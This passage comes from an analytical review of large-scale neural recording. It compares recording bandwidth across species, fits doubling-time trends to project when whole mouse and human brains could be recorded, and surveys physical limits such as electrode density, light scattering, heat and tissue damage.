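Because these recordings differ so much in speed, recording bandwidth is a fairer basis for comparison than neuron count alone. Bandwidth is the number of neurons multiplied by the sampling rate, which is capped at 200 per second. The million-neuron mouse recording has a bandwidth of 2 million samples per second, about 0.014% of the 14 billion needed to capture a whole mouse brain. To reach full capture, researchers would have to record 70 times as many neurons 100 times as fast.

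The table applies the same calculation to other recordings. The fourth column shows each recording's bandwidth as a share of the bandwidth needed to sample every neuron in an animal of that species 200 times per second. For electrodes, the calculation uses the capped rate.

| Recording | Neurons × samples per second | Bandwidth (samples per second) | Share of the full amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, calcium imaging | 150 × 1.7 | 255 | 0.4% |
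| Zebrafish larva, calcium imaging | 70,000 × 1 | 70,000 | 0.35% |
| Zebrafish larva, voltage imaging | 25,000 × 200 | 5 million | 25% |
| Mouse, light beads microscopy | 1,000,000 × 2 | 2 million | 0.014% |
| Mouse, several electrode probes | 5,000 × 200 | 1 million | 0.007% |
| Human, one Neuropixels probe | 100 × 200 | 20,000 | 0.0000001% |

By this measure, the zebrafish voltage recording captured more than twice as much as the million-neuron mouse recording, with one-fortieth as many neurons. An experiment that recorded 5,000 neurons with electrodes, which is at or above the upper end of current practice, would come within a factor of two of the mouse recording. The calcium recordings of the worm and zebrafish look nearly complete or at least half complete by neuron count, but they capture less than half a percent of the full bandwidth. The worm's figure is the least meaningful, because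 most of its neurons do not spike and may not need 200 samples per second.

The cap affects the ranking. With the cap at 200 samples per second, 5,000 neurons recorded with electrodes have half the bandwidth of a million neurons filmed at two samples per second. If the cap were 1,000, they would have two and a half times the bandwidth of the filmed neurons. No single cap suits every purpose, since a researcher who wants only average firing rates needs far fewer samples than one who studies spike timing.

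Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recording bandwidth has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. Electrode recordings went from a few hundred neurons to several thousand, calcium imaging from a few thousand to about a million, and voltage imaging from hundreds to tens of thousands. Electrode counts grew only about ten- or twentyfold, so much of the gain came from optical methods. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the team's short summary, gives a slower rate of about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, which would mean only about fifteenfold growth between 2008 and 2025. Both figures could be right if growth was much slower before 2008, but they are too far apart to give a precise estimate of recent progress.

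### What the recordings leave out

Bandwidth measures only electrical activity and the calcium signals it produces. It excludes neuromodulators, which are signalling chemicals that include neuropeptides. Researchers have fluorescent sensors for several neuromodulators in mice, including dopamine, serotonin, acetylcholine and norepinephrine, and for a few neuropeptides such as oxytocin. But chemical surveys have found 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, about half of them classical neuropeptides. Even the worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and one project identified 461 pairings between worm peptides and the receptors they activate. Two brains with the same recorded spikes could therefore be in different chemical states and respond differently to the next input.

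Even long recordings cover little of an animal's life. A laboratory mouse lives two to three years, and the nearly 20 hours of the MICrONS recordings are about a thousandth of that. Bleaching and light damage are much of the reason recordings are so short. Pausing between recordings helps, because neurons replace their fluorescent proteins over hours to days. Flores-Valle and colleagues filmed flies for 30 seconds every five minutes over a week and collected more than 15 hours of data, though only from small numbers of neurons. Learning and ageing happen over days to years, so a recording of a few hours would miss most of the changes they cause, even if it captured every neuron.

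The largest recordings come from animals that cannot behave naturally. A zebrafish larva hunts by darting at prey from below, reaching 10 centimetres per second and turning at up to 600 degrees per second. Some microscopes can follow a swimming larva by moving its chamber to cancel out its motion, but this makes the fish swim less often, more slowly and over shorter distances. Most of these microscopes also restrict the vertical movement the fish needs for hunting. Researchers have recorded neurons in flies during tethered flight, but only four or five pairs at a time. Large-scale recording remains almost entirely out of reach during courtship, fighting and free flight, even though a fly's brain is small enough that researchers have already mapped its complete wiring.

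## Extrapolating the counts to whole brains

If the number of recorded neurons keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a whole-brain recording depends on three quantities: the doubling time, the number of neurons in the brain, and the number that researchers can record now. The formula is:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(target neurons / neurons recorded now)

The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons recorded. The largest electrode recordings hold about 5,000 neurons, on a generous estimate. A mouse brain has 14,000 times as many, so reaching it would take 13.8 doublings, and reaching a human brain would take 24. Calcium imaging has recorded a million neurons, so it would need 6.1 doublings to reach a mouse brain and 16.4 to reach a human one.

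Electrode recording has gone through about 12 doublings since the 1950s, when researchers recorded one neuron at a time. Extending this trend to the whole mouse brain would require slightly more than 12 further doublings, and extending it to the whole human brain would require about 24.

Errors in the starting count matter little. If electrodes could already record 10,000 neurons instead of 5,000, the wait would be one doubling shorter, or five to seven years at the usual estimates. The 90% threshold for full capture matters even less, since it shortens the wait by about a year at most. An error in the doubling time matters much more because it applies to every doubling. If the doubling time were one year longer, an electrode recording of the whole mouse brain would come 14 years later, and one of the human brain 24 years later.

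### Estimates of the doubling time

Published estimates of the time it takes for the number of simultaneously recorded neurons to double range from 3.6 to 7.4 years for electrodes and are two years or less for imaging. In 2021 the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault refitted the data that Urai and colleagues had released, and described the results in the xcorr post. Stevenson, whose running estimate was then six years, repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

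Three years later, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) refitted the trend to a larger dataset in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, many of which depend on ever-larger recordings. They used a large language model to help find relevant papers, combined the results with the two earlier datasets, and fitted the recordings made after 1990.

| Source | Data | Model | Doubling time |
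|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording | Electrodes, 56 studies from the 1950s on | Straight line through log counts | 7.4 ± 0.4 years |
| xcorr | Electrodes, data to 2021 | Poisson regression | 4.5 years |
| xcorr | Electrodes, data to 2021 | Double exponential | 3.6 years, as of 2021 |
| Stevenson's re-analysis, reported by xcorr | Electrodes | Several models | 4.5 to 5.6 years |
| Mineault and colleagues | Electrodes, after 1990 | Bayesian straight line through log counts | 5.2 ± 0.2 years |
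| xcorr | Imaging, data to 2021 | Negative binomial regression | Just under 2 years |
| Mineault and colleagues | Imaging, after 1990 | Bayesian straight line through log counts | 1.6 ± 0.2 years |

All the refits for electrodes give a shorter doubling time than the 2011 paper, but they are not independent, because Mineault worked on most of them and they reuse many of the same studies. Stevenson Lab's web page for the running dataset still gives the doubling time as approximately seven years.

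The margins in the table are much narrower than the differences between the fits. Changing the 7.4-year doubling time by its margin of 0.4 years moves the electrode date for a whole mouse brain by five or six years in either direction. Using a doubling time of 5.2 years instead makes the date 30 years earlier.

### Why the model changes the answer

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the counts gives every study equal weight, whether it comes from the slow decades before 1990 or the faster ones since. Poisson regression gives large counts more weight. It assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean, so the typical scatter is the square root of the expected count. A study expected to record 4 neurons can easily be off by 2, or 50%, while one expected to record 1,000 should be off by only about 32, or 3%. The fitted curve therefore has to pass close to the large recent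 counts but can miss the small early ones by a large percentage. If growth has sped up, this produces a steeper line, and Mineault noted that his line fit the early decades badly.

He then tried a double exponential, a curve whose doubling time shrinks over time. Some people argue that technologies in general progress this way, and that the acceleration is visible only over long periods, as in more than a century of growth in computing power per dollar. The double exponential fit the electrode data much better than the straight line did. Its doubling time had fallen to 3.6 years by 2021 (95% interval 3.5 to 3.7).

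That interval is probably far too narrow. Under the Poisson model, large counts should agree within a few percent, but electrode studies from the same year can differ several-fold. A model that underestimates the scatter in its data also underestimates the uncertainty of its results. The optical data were too scattered for the Poisson model to work, so Mineault switched to a negative binomial model, which allows extra scatter. The fitting procedure did not converge on how much to allow, so he set the amount by hand. He warned that the results "could swing wildly" as more data came in.

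The starting year affects the result in a similar way to the weights. In 2024, Mineault and colleagues again fitted a straight line to the logarithms, but still got 5.2 years for electrodes. Much of the difference from 7.4 is probably because they left out the slow decades before 1990 and added newer recordings.

Which rate to use depends on whether the recent acceleration will last. Nine of the ten largest electrode recordings that Mineault and colleagues found used Neuropixels probes with several shanks, so the 5.2-year estimate already includes much of the benefit from that one device. Seventy years of data, with most of the high counts from one type of probe, are weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating, as the double exponential assumes.

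A good fit to past data also doesn't show where growth will stop. Many technologies follow a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. When the count is at 1% of the ceiling, a logistic curve is only about 1% below the exponential it started from, and at 10% it is about 10% below. Several-fold scatter between studies would hide either gap. The data so far could therefore look much the same even if physical limits capped counts at only ten times today's largest.

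### Dates for the mouse and human brain

The table below applies the formula starting in 2025 with 5,000 neurons for electrodes and a million for imaging. The calculated dates show when the count would equal the number of neurons in the brain if the trend continued unchanged, and they are not forecasts.

| Method and doubling time | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes, 7.4 years | 2127 | 2203 |
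| Electrodes, 5.2 years | 2097 | 2150 |
| Electrodes, 4.5 years | 2087 | 2133 |
| Electrodes, 3.6 years, held constant | 2075 | 2112 |
| Imaging, 2 years | 2037 | 2058 |
| Imaging, 1.6 years | 2035 | 2051 |

The projected date depends more on whether neurons are recorded with electrodes or imaging than on the choice of statistical model. On the 2024 estimates, imaging would reach the whole mouse brain about 60 years before electrodes, because it starts with 200 times as many neurons and grows faster. But electrodes record single spikes, while the million-neuron imaging recording took only two samples per second. If imaging followed its trend to 70 million neurons at the same sampling rate, it would cover a whole mouse brain in 2035 but still fall short of full capture.

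Recording bandwidth, which includes speed, gives a better idea of the distance to full capture. The largest mouse recording took 2 million samples per second, and a whole mouse brain needs 14 billion, which is 12.8 doublings more. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that bandwidth has grown a hundredfold since 2008, or one doubling every 2.6 years. At that rate, bandwidth would be enough for a mouse brain in about 2058 and a human brain in about 2084. The team's short summary gives a slower rate of fivefold per decade, or one doubling every 4.3 years, which would move the dates to about 2080 and 2124. These dates are also just arithmetic, and they are still optimistic because a recording can have enough bandwidth and be too noisy to show single spikes.

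Noise is a particular problem for the imaging trend. Mineault and colleagues note that they did not measure the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how clearly a neuron's signal stands out from the background. This ratio is fairly constant across electrode recordings but varies widely in imaging, depending on how much out-of-focus light reaches the detector and how large an area the microscope focuses on. One-photon and two-photon microscopes can therefore record the same number of neurons with very different quality. Mineault and colleagues expect that as imaging approaches whole-brain coverage, researchers will improve the signal and add neurons more slowly. The trend could therefore slow even without a physical barrier.

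The imaging trend may also be steeper than it would be for mammals alone, because some of the high counts came from zebrafish larvae, which are small, transparent and easy to film. By 2013, researchers had already filmed about 80,000 of a larva's 100,000 neurons. Any further growth in the record, including the next 70-fold increase, had to come from animals with larger and more opaque brains.

### What has happened since 2021

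Since 2021, the record appears to have grown more slowly than the fast imaging trend predicts. Demas and colleagues reported their million-neuron mouse recording that year, and a million was still the largest figure in the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues in 2025. With a doubling time of 1.6 years, the record should have reached 6 to 7 million by then, depending on which months one counts from. Even with a doubling time of two years, it should have passed 4 million.

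Recordings in the meantime improved in other ways. For example, the December 2025 recording through all the layers of a mouse's visual cortex went deeper but covered only 14,005 neurons. This fits the expectation that researchers will give up higher counts to get better data, although four years without a new record could also be chance.

The stall is weaker evidence against the estimated 1.6-year doubling time than it seems, because Mineault and colleagues fitted a line through many studies, and the 2021 recording was far above it. They predict that imaging should reach 10 million neurons in 2035. Doubling every 1.6 years from a million in 2025 would give 76 million, so the prediction appears to come from the fitted line. That line would pass through about 130,000 neurons in 2025 and reach a million only around 2030. Typical large recordings could therefore follow the trend for years without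 breaking the record.

For imaging, the table of dates mistakenly applies the slope of the line to the record as a starting point. If the projection starts from the line itself, imaging would reach every neuron in a mouse brain around 2040 and in a human brain around 2056. Each date is only five years later than the one in the table, because the trend is so fast. A slowdown in growth would change the dates much more.

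The growth of the record suggests a slower rate. It rose from about 80,000 neurons in 2013 to a million in 2021, doubling every 2.2 years. It had not risen further by 2025, and measuring to that year lengthens the doubling time to 3.3 years. At that rate, a recording of the whole mouse brain would come in about 2045 and of the human brain in about 2079. Two recordings in different species are a weak basis for a trend, but the comparison shows how much a few years without a new record can change the result.

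The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) gives a similar rough figure. It puts current recordings in small animals at tens of thousands to millions of neurons, about 100 times more than 25 years ago, which is a doubling every 3.8 years. Starting from a million neurons, recordings growing at that rate would cover a whole mouse brain in about 2048 and a whole human brain in about 2087.

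The number of neurons recorded with electrodes has grown faster than its trend. The record in 2016 was about 500 neurons, in a monkey, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Caltech reposted. Doubling every 7.4 years would have raised this to about 1,200 by 2025, and doubling every 5.2 years to about 1,700. The record is now several thousand, mostly thanks to Neuropixels. The comparison is loose because the recent recordings come from mice, which are easier to fit with several probes, but it is evidence against using the 2011 rate for the past decade.

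The DARPA programme was also an attempt to break the trend with money. It offered $60 million to develop, within four years, a device suitable for people that could record a million neurons at once. Going from 500 neurons to a million takes 11 doublings, so the count would have had to double every four or five months. Michael Roukes, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology who planned to apply, called the schedule "extremely aggressive". Nine years later, electrode recordings had still reached only about 5,000 neurons, even in mice. Mineault and colleagues think that concerted investment could still break the trend, especially for electrodes. DARPA's experience suggests that this would take far more than one $60 million programme.

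### Published projections

Researchers who have studied the trend disagree widely about what it implies. In the same MIT Technology Review article, Kording said that at the current pace "we'll all be dead before we can record even part of a mouse brain". He was referring to electrodes, and his claim is consistent with the trend if "part" means a substantial fraction. Going from 500 neurons to 1% of a mouse brain takes 10.5 doublings, or 73 years at one doubling every seven years. Calcium imaging passed 1% within about five years of his remark. The article excludes such recordings from the trend because they do not show exactly when each spike occurred.

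This was more pessimistic than his 2011 paper with Stevenson, which left open the possibility of recording the whole human brain but gave no date. Musacchio argues that whole-brain recording was never the paper's real claim. Still, at the paper's rate of one doubling every 7.4 years, growing from about 250 neurons to the 100 billion then attributed to the human brain would take 28.6 doublings, or more than two centuries.

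Urai and colleagues suggested in 2021 that whole-brain recordings of single neurons in mice might become possible in "between two decades and a century", or from about 2041 to 2121. Extending the electrode trend at 7.4 years per doubling gives a date close to the later one. To reach the earlier date, the number of neurons recorded by imaging would have to double every 3.3 years from a million. That is much slower than either published estimate for imaging and about the same as the growth of the record since 2013. The wide range reflects uncertainty about which method will succeed. The estimate is for recording single neurons, not necessarily for resolving every spike.

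The xcorr post was more optimistic. It projected that electrodes could record a million neurons by 2045, leaving aside physical limits and changes in technology. Starting from 5,000 neurons in 2025, this would require a doubling every 2.6 years, faster than any of the electrode rates in the table because the double exponential keeps accelerating. A million neurons would be only 1.4% of a mouse brain. Mineault thought that recording all of the human brain's roughly 100 billion neurons within 25 years was unlikely with electrodes but possible with light, if progress continued and someone solved the problem of light scattering in tissue. The number of neurons imaged would have to double every 1.5 years, starting from a million, to reach that total by 2046, slightly faster than even the 2024 estimate.

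By 2024, with more data and 14 co-authors, he had become more cautious about electrodes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* predicts that recordings of 10,000 neurons, about one seven-thousandth of those in a mouse brain, will be commonplace in 2035. Mineault and colleagues also state that, by simple extrapolation, recording every neuron will not be feasible on the timescales relevant to AI safety, so researchers must rely on samples. This conclusion fits their electrode trend but is harder to reconcile with their imaging trend, which reaches every neuron in a mouse by about 2040. It makes more sense given that they expect imaging to shift from quantity to quality, and if they meant a human brain.

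Others doubt that any single trend can support a long-range forecast. *Project*, an online proposal to measure progress across neuroscience, notes that advances are often discontinuous and come from unexpected directions. Light beads microscopy, for example, brought a sudden jump to a million neurons, followed by four years without a larger recording. *Project* adds that a breakthrough may combine several technologies, such as a genetic change that makes neurons easier to record and a better recording device, and that tracking each technology separately would miss it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), by contrast, describes neuroscience as slow and its yearly advances as mostly incremental, though small improvements in most years do not rule out an occasional leap.

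Some published forecasts are for simulating whole brains rather than recording them. *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (Igarashi, 2025) examined trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, connectomes and large-scale recordings of activity to estimate when researchers could simulate a whole brain at the level of individual cells. The estimates were about 2034 for the mouse, about 2044 for the marmoset, a small monkey, and probably later than 2044 for humans. The mouse estimate does not independently support whole-brain recording by 2035, even though it is within a year of the fastest imaging date. A simulation can include a model of every neuron without anyone having recorded every neuron, because its builders can fill in missing values from samples of each cell type.

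Arithmetic mistakes have also produced dates that are far too early. One estimate, from an online discussion of brain interfaces and AI alignment, gave 2030 for recording every neuron in a mouse brain and 2104 for a human brain. It assumed 10,000 neurons at the start, a doubling time of 7.4 years, and brains of 100 million and 100 billion neurons. On those assumptions, the mouse brain is 13.3 doublings, or 98 years, away and the human brain 23.3 doublings, or 172 years. Counting from 2023, the dates should have been about 2121 and 2195. The 74-year gap between mouse and human was correct, but the estimate allowed only seven years for the mouse, enough for one doubling to about 20,000 neurons.

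## Physical limits on recording from living tissue

Physical facts limit how far neural recording can grow, including how far a neuron's voltage spreads, how much light gets through tissue and how much heat a brain can tolerate. These facts are the strongest reason to think that full capture of a mammalian brain is a long way off. In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) worked out the limits for a mouse brain. The group included Kording, who had co-written the survey behind the seven-year doubling time. They concluded that every existing method would have to improve by orders of magnitude, but they did not find full capture physically impossible. They called their figures first approximations and expected people to dispute them.

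### What a mouse brain can tolerate

Marblestone and colleagues assumed a brain of 75 million neurons that occupies 420 cubic millimetres and weighs half a gram. They required 1,000 samples per second from every neuron, because the exact timing of spikes may matter to how a network works. This rate is five times the 200 samples per second at which recording bandwidth is capped. If each sample is one bit (spike or no spike), the brain produces 75 billion bits per second, which they rounded up to 100 billion.

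The true data rate could be much higher or somewhat lower. An electrode's full signal takes about 10 bits per sample and 10,000 samples per second, which is 100 times as much data. On the other hand, most samples contain no spike, so a device could compress them. If a neuron fires five times per second, the probability *p* of a spike in any millisecond is 0.005. Information theory then gives the minimum number of bits per second:

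*H* = 1,000 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] ≈ 45

Compression could therefore shrink this neuron's data about twentyfold. It would save nothing for a neuron that fires 500 times per second.

Marblestone and colleagues based their heat limit on the assumption that brain tissue can stay 2 °C warmer than normal for hours without severe damage. Blood does most of the cooling. At normal flow, it removes about 38 milliwatts from half a gram of tissue that is 2 °C warmer than the blood. They therefore allowed a recording device 40 milliwatts, compared with the roughly 15 milliwatts that a mouse brain uses. The real limit is probably higher, because they ignored heat that escapes through the brain's surface, which matters in a brain less than a centimetre across. The tissue also takes two or three minutes to warm up, so a very short recording could use more power.

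The third assumption is that inserted hardware may displace at most 1% of the brain's volume. Marblestone and colleagues called this a first guess, because nobody had established how much displacement a brain can tolerate. Researchers had put 96 electrodes into rats and 704 into macaques without destroying function, but those electrodes displaced less than 0.1% and 0.01% of the brain, respectively. The harm also depends on the hardware's shape, since a thin sheet that cuts long-range fibres could do more damage than needles with the same volume. Densely packed implants could also damage enough blood vessels to cause a stroke.

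### How many electrodes a brain would need

The voltage of a spike fades quickly with distance. Measurements in salamander retina and cat cortex found that it falls to about 37% of its strength every 28 micrometres. If the spike of a neuron touching the electrode is 100 times as strong as the background noise, the greatest distance at which the electrode can detect a neuron is:

28 × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometres

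Better electrodes would not help much. Making the signal ten times clearer would extend the range only to about 190 micrometres.

About 800 neurons lie within 130 micrometres of an electrode in the mouse cortex. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that 130,000 electrodes would be enough for the whole brain if software could tell all the neurons around each electrode apart. But they estimated that one electrode's voltage trace could carry at most 40,000 bits per second about the more distant 400 of those neurons. Reporting the state of each of these 400 neurons every millisecond takes 400,000 bits per second, or about 20,000 with ideal compression. Separating all the neurons is therefore barely possible even in theory, and real spikes are harder to separate than the theory assumes because many have similar shapes. The estimated number of electrodes depends heavily on how many neurons software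 can distinguish at each one.

| Spike sorting | Neurons per electrode | Electrodes for a mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 800 in range, with overlap between electrodes | 130,000 |
| Near the theoretical limit | 100 | 750,000 |
| Optimistic estimate for 2013 software | 10 | 7.5 million |

Actual yields are lower still. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed recent devices and found that they usually distinguish no more than about three neurons per electrode. At that yield, recording every neuron in a mouse brain would require 25 million electrodes.

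### How thin the wires would have to be

Each electrode needs a wire to the surface of the brain, and together the wires must stay within the 1% volume limit. For 7.5 million electrodes, the calculation goes as follows:

1. One percent of 420 cubic millimetres is 4.2 cubic millimetres, or 4.2 billion cubic micrometres.
2. Divided among 7.5 million wires, this leaves 560 cubic micrometres for each.
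3. A wire has to run about 4 millimetres (4,000 micrometres) on average, so its cross-section can be at most 0.14 square micrometres.
4. A round wire with that cross-section has a radius of √(0.14/π), or about 0.2 micrometres.

Microchip manufacturers routinely make features this small, so Marblestone and colleagues thought volume alone was unlikely to rule out recording a whole mouse brain with electrodes. For a human brain, the same calculation gives a radius of about 0.09 micrometres, and the wires would have to be around 6 centimetres long.

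Such wires are much harder to insert than to make. Kaszás and colleagues report that an unsupported probe has to be about 5 micrometres thick to enter the cortex without buckling. Stiffness falls with the fourth power of the diameter, so a probe half as thick is one-sixteenth as stiff. If all 7.5 million wires were 5 micrometres thick, they would take up about 590 cubic millimetres, more than the volume of the mouse brain.

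Engineers can reduce the volume by putting many electrodes on one shank, as Neuropixels probes do. Kaszás and colleagues calculated how many shanks it would take to record the roughly 92,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. With three neurons per electrode and 50 electrodes per shank, it would take about 600 shanks, each at most 4.6 micrometres thick, which is slightly too thin to avoid buckling. With 100 neurons per electrode, about 60 shanks would be enough, and each could be nearly 15 micrometres thick. Whether the shanks can be stiff enough therefore depends partly on how many neurons spike-sorting software can distinguish per electrode.

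All these electrodes also need recording circuits. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*, published in June 2025, describes a Neuropixels probe that has 4,416 recording sites along a 45-millimetre shank but can read only 384 at a time. Reading 7.5 million electrodes at once would take the channels of about 19,500 such probes.

### Scattered light and heat from lasers

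Visible and near-infrared light typically travels only 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue before it scatters. A one-photon microscope can image to a depth of at most a few times that distance. Two-photon microscopes go deeper because a fluorescent molecule glows only if it absorbs two infrared photons almost simultaneously, which happens only where the laser is focused. Any fluorescence that reaches the detector must have come from that point, even if it scattered on the way out.

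This method needs intense laser pulses, and nearly all their energy ends up as heat. Marblestone and colleagues assumed the minimum, one pulse of 0.1 nanojoules per neuron per frame. For 100 million neurons (a rounded figure for the mouse) and 1,000 frames per second, the power would be:

100,000,000 × 1,000 × 0.1 nanojoules = 10 watts

This is 250 times the heat limit. Some microscopes use a dozen pulses at each spot, which would produce more heat, and three-photon microscopy needs stronger pulses.

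Under the same assumptions, a limit of 40 milliwatts allows at most 400 million pulses per second, enough to sample the mouse's 70 million neurons about six times per second. At that rate, a microscope could film every neuron but not resolve single spikes. It would collect about 3% of the 14 billion samples per second needed for full capture.

In practice, the limit is tighter than this because microscopes also illuminate the spaces between cells. The light beads microscope that filmed a million neurons delivers 141 million pulses per second, about a third of the 400 million. Most of these pulses hit extra points on or around the same neurons. Covering more of the brain at the same speed would require aiming at cells more selectively or using indicators that need less light.

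Marblestone and colleagues suggested using quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals that absorb pairs of photons hundreds of times more readily than fluorescent proteins do. Quantum dots could lower the power needed to record a whole mouse brain to about 100 milliwatts, still more than twice the limit. Researchers would also have to get the crystals into neurons and make their brightness depend on voltage.

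Another possibility is bioluminescence, in which neurons make their own light, as fireflies do. Heat would no longer be a problem because no laser is needed. Neurons across the whole brain would need to emit only about 0.1 milliwatts of light in total for a detector to collect 100 photons from each neuron every millisecond. That assumes an indicator that glows at an infrared wavelength of 1,700 nanometres, which tissue scatters less than visible light, but in 2013 all activity indicators worked in visible light. Each neuron would also use about 600 million molecules of ATP, the cell's chemical fuel, every minute, a considerable but manageable share of the 3 billion or so that a typical cell can make in that time.

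Scanning speed is a separate limit, because each neuron's glow has to fade before the next pulse. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that this takes 0.1 to 1 nanosecond. Even at 0.1 nanoseconds per neuron, one beam could scan a mouse brain only about 100 times per second. Light beads microscopy takes 7 nanoseconds per point, so at one point per neuron it would take half a second to scan the whole brain. Using several beams would make scanning faster but would not reduce the heat per sample.

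### Magnetic resonance and wireless sensors

Magnetic resonance imaging avoids both scattering and surgery. The scanner excites hydrogen nuclei in the brain's water with radio pulses, then detects the signals they emit as they recover. Recovery takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, which limits how often the scanner can take independent measurements. A water molecule also drifts about 37 micrometres in 100 milliseconds. Neurons in the mouse cortex are only about 22 micrometres apart on average, so the image of each one blurs into those of its neighbours. Measuring for just 10 milliseconds would reduce the drift to 12 micrometres but leave a much weaker signal.

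The main obstacle for magnetic resonance is the contrast agent, not heat. Ordinary functional scans track slow changes in blood oxygen, so researchers would need an agent that responds directly to neural activity, and they would have to deliver enough of it throughout the brain.

Another proposal is to scatter tiny wireless sensors among the neurons. Each would detect nearby spikes, convert them to digital data and transmit them out of the head. Marblestone and colleagues considered letting immune cells carry the sensors into the brain, since some of these cells can swallow particles 20 micrometres wide. But the electronics would produce too much heat. With circuits as efficient as those in commercial radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, sensors for a whole mouse brain would draw about 8 watts, or 200 times the limit. Amplifying the signals from 7.5 million electrodes would alone take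 about 500 milliwatts.

Two radio antennas have to be roughly a wavelength apart to work as independent channels. At 10 gigahertz, the wavelength is 3 centimetres, several times the width of a mouse brain, so the sensors would have to share one channel. Sending 100 billion bits per second through that channel would take too much power. Higher frequencies carry more data, but tissue absorbs them more strongly.

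### A design for recording the whole cortex

Kleinfeld, Luan and colleagues (2019), in *Can One Concurrently Record Electrical Spikes from Every Neuron in a Mammalian Brain?*, were more hopeful about electrodes. They used rough calculations of mechanical strength, electrical noise, available space and heat to argue that rigid electrodes could record essentially every neuron in the cortex, if made from materials that already exist but are unusual in neural probes.

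The proposed probe is a thin diamond needle coated with five layers, according to *Wired to Think*, a UC San Diego article about the work. The innermost layer contains the wires. Next come an insulating mineral layer, a conducting shield that blocks electrical interference, a second insulating layer, and the electrodes on the outside. A grid of these needles would cover the cortex. Diamond is exceptionally stiff, so a diamond needle can be thinner than a silicon one without buckling.

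The team included Timothy Harris, who helped develop Neuropixels. They had considered other approaches at workshops in 2014 and 2017. They set aside embedded radios as physically unfeasible and concluded that light scattering would limit optical methods. Partha Mitra, a physicist on the team, pointed out that dense wiring violates no physical principle, since brains pack enormous numbers of signal-carrying fibres into a small space.

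At three neurons per electrode, a yield based on those Kaszás and colleagues found, recording all 8.6 million neurons in the mouse neocortex would take about 2.9 million electrodes. At 50 electrodes per needle, that is about 57,000 needles. By the 1% rule, the needles could together displace only a hundredth of the cortex's volume. The electrodes would need 7,500 times as many channels as a Neuropixels probe reads at once.

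Marblestone and colleagues estimate that an amplifier needs at least about 0.06 microwatts, which implies a total of about 170 milliwatts for these electrodes. That is more than four times their limit for the whole brain, and real amplifiers draw several times the minimum. However, the amplifiers could be placed outside the brain, where their heat would be easier to remove. Kleinfeld and colleagues included heat from the electronics in their calculations and still considered the design feasible.

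The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that wires could fit into the available volume. Marblestone and colleagues considered the whole mouse brain, where a wire has to run 4 millimetres on average. Kleinfeld and colleagues chose the cortex, which is only about 1.2 millimetres thick, and shorter needles resist buckling better. But even a perfect recording of the neocortex would capture only about 12% of the neurons in a mouse brain. Kleinfeld and colleagues said researchers would need better flexible electrodes before they could record from the brainstem and spinal cord of a moving animal.

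Neither analysis estimated when anyone would build such a device. Even if calculations show that a needle would be strong enough and its signal clear enough, someone still has to manufacture tens of thousands of needles, insert them without tearing blood vessels and connect millions of electrodes. In 2022, *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review of recordings across brain areas, suggested only that advanced probes "may someday" record most neurons in the cortex. A Stanford talk by a developer of Neuropixels discussed the prospects for another 10- to 50-fold increase in capacity. From today's 5,000 neurons, that would mean 50,000 to 250,000, still less than 3% of the mouse neocortex. The same talk reported that different spike-sorting programs often gave alarmingly different results, so it is unclear how much of the extra data would be reliable.

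By 2025, experimental probes had come close to the required thickness, but only over short distances. Kaszás and colleagues describe a silicon probe with 256 electrodes that recorded 259 neurons at once. Its shanks were 66 micrometres apart and 5 by 10 micrometres in cross-section, but the narrow part of each shank was only 200 micrometres long, and the base had to be 25 to 40 micrometres wide to prevent buckling.

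Kaszás and colleagues doubt that thousands of rigid shanks could work, mainly because the brain reacts to foreign objects. Scar tissue forms around larger probes, and neurons can die up to 100 micrometres away. Even sixteen carbon fibres, each 7 micrometres thick, caused a measurable reaction and stretched the neurons around them. But in another experiment, 32 short needles 400 micrometres apart caused no more inflammation than opening the skull and the membrane beneath it. Kaszás and colleagues acknowledge that the brain's response to thousands of very fine probes is hard to predict because most studies involve fewer, thicker ones.

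### The butcher number

The butcher number, a term credited to the neuroscientist Markus Meister, is the number of neurons destroyed for each neuron recorded. Informal estimates put it at about 200 for a Utah array and about 2.5 for a Neuropixels probe.

To see why full capture needs a butcher number close to zero, suppose that a brain starts with *N* neurons and that researchers record *R* of them. If the butcher number is *b*, the electrodes destroy *bR* neurons. The recorded and destroyed neurons cannot add up to more than *N*, so the largest share that researchers could record is:

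*R*/*N* = 1/(1 + *b*)

With a butcher number of 2.5, researchers could record at most 29% of the original neurons, and with 200, only 0.5%. To record 90%, they would need a butcher number of about 0.11 or less. They could instead calculate the percentage from only the surviving neurons, but a brain that has lost most of its neurons no longer works as it did.

Kaszás and colleagues estimated butcher numbers for many devices and set a target below 0.05. The last column below shows the results of applying the formula to their estimates.

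| Device | Neurons destroyed per neuron recorded | Largest share that could be recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Utah arrays in patients | About 270 to 290 | 0.3 to 0.4% |
| Neuropixels in patients | 6.5 to 8.7 | 10 to 13% |
| Neuropixels in animals | 4.6 | 18% |
| Carbon fibres | 1.6 to 4.3 | 19 to 39% |
| Flexible threads inserted with thin rods | 1.5 to 8.3 | 11 to 40% |
| Target | Below 0.05 | More than 95% |

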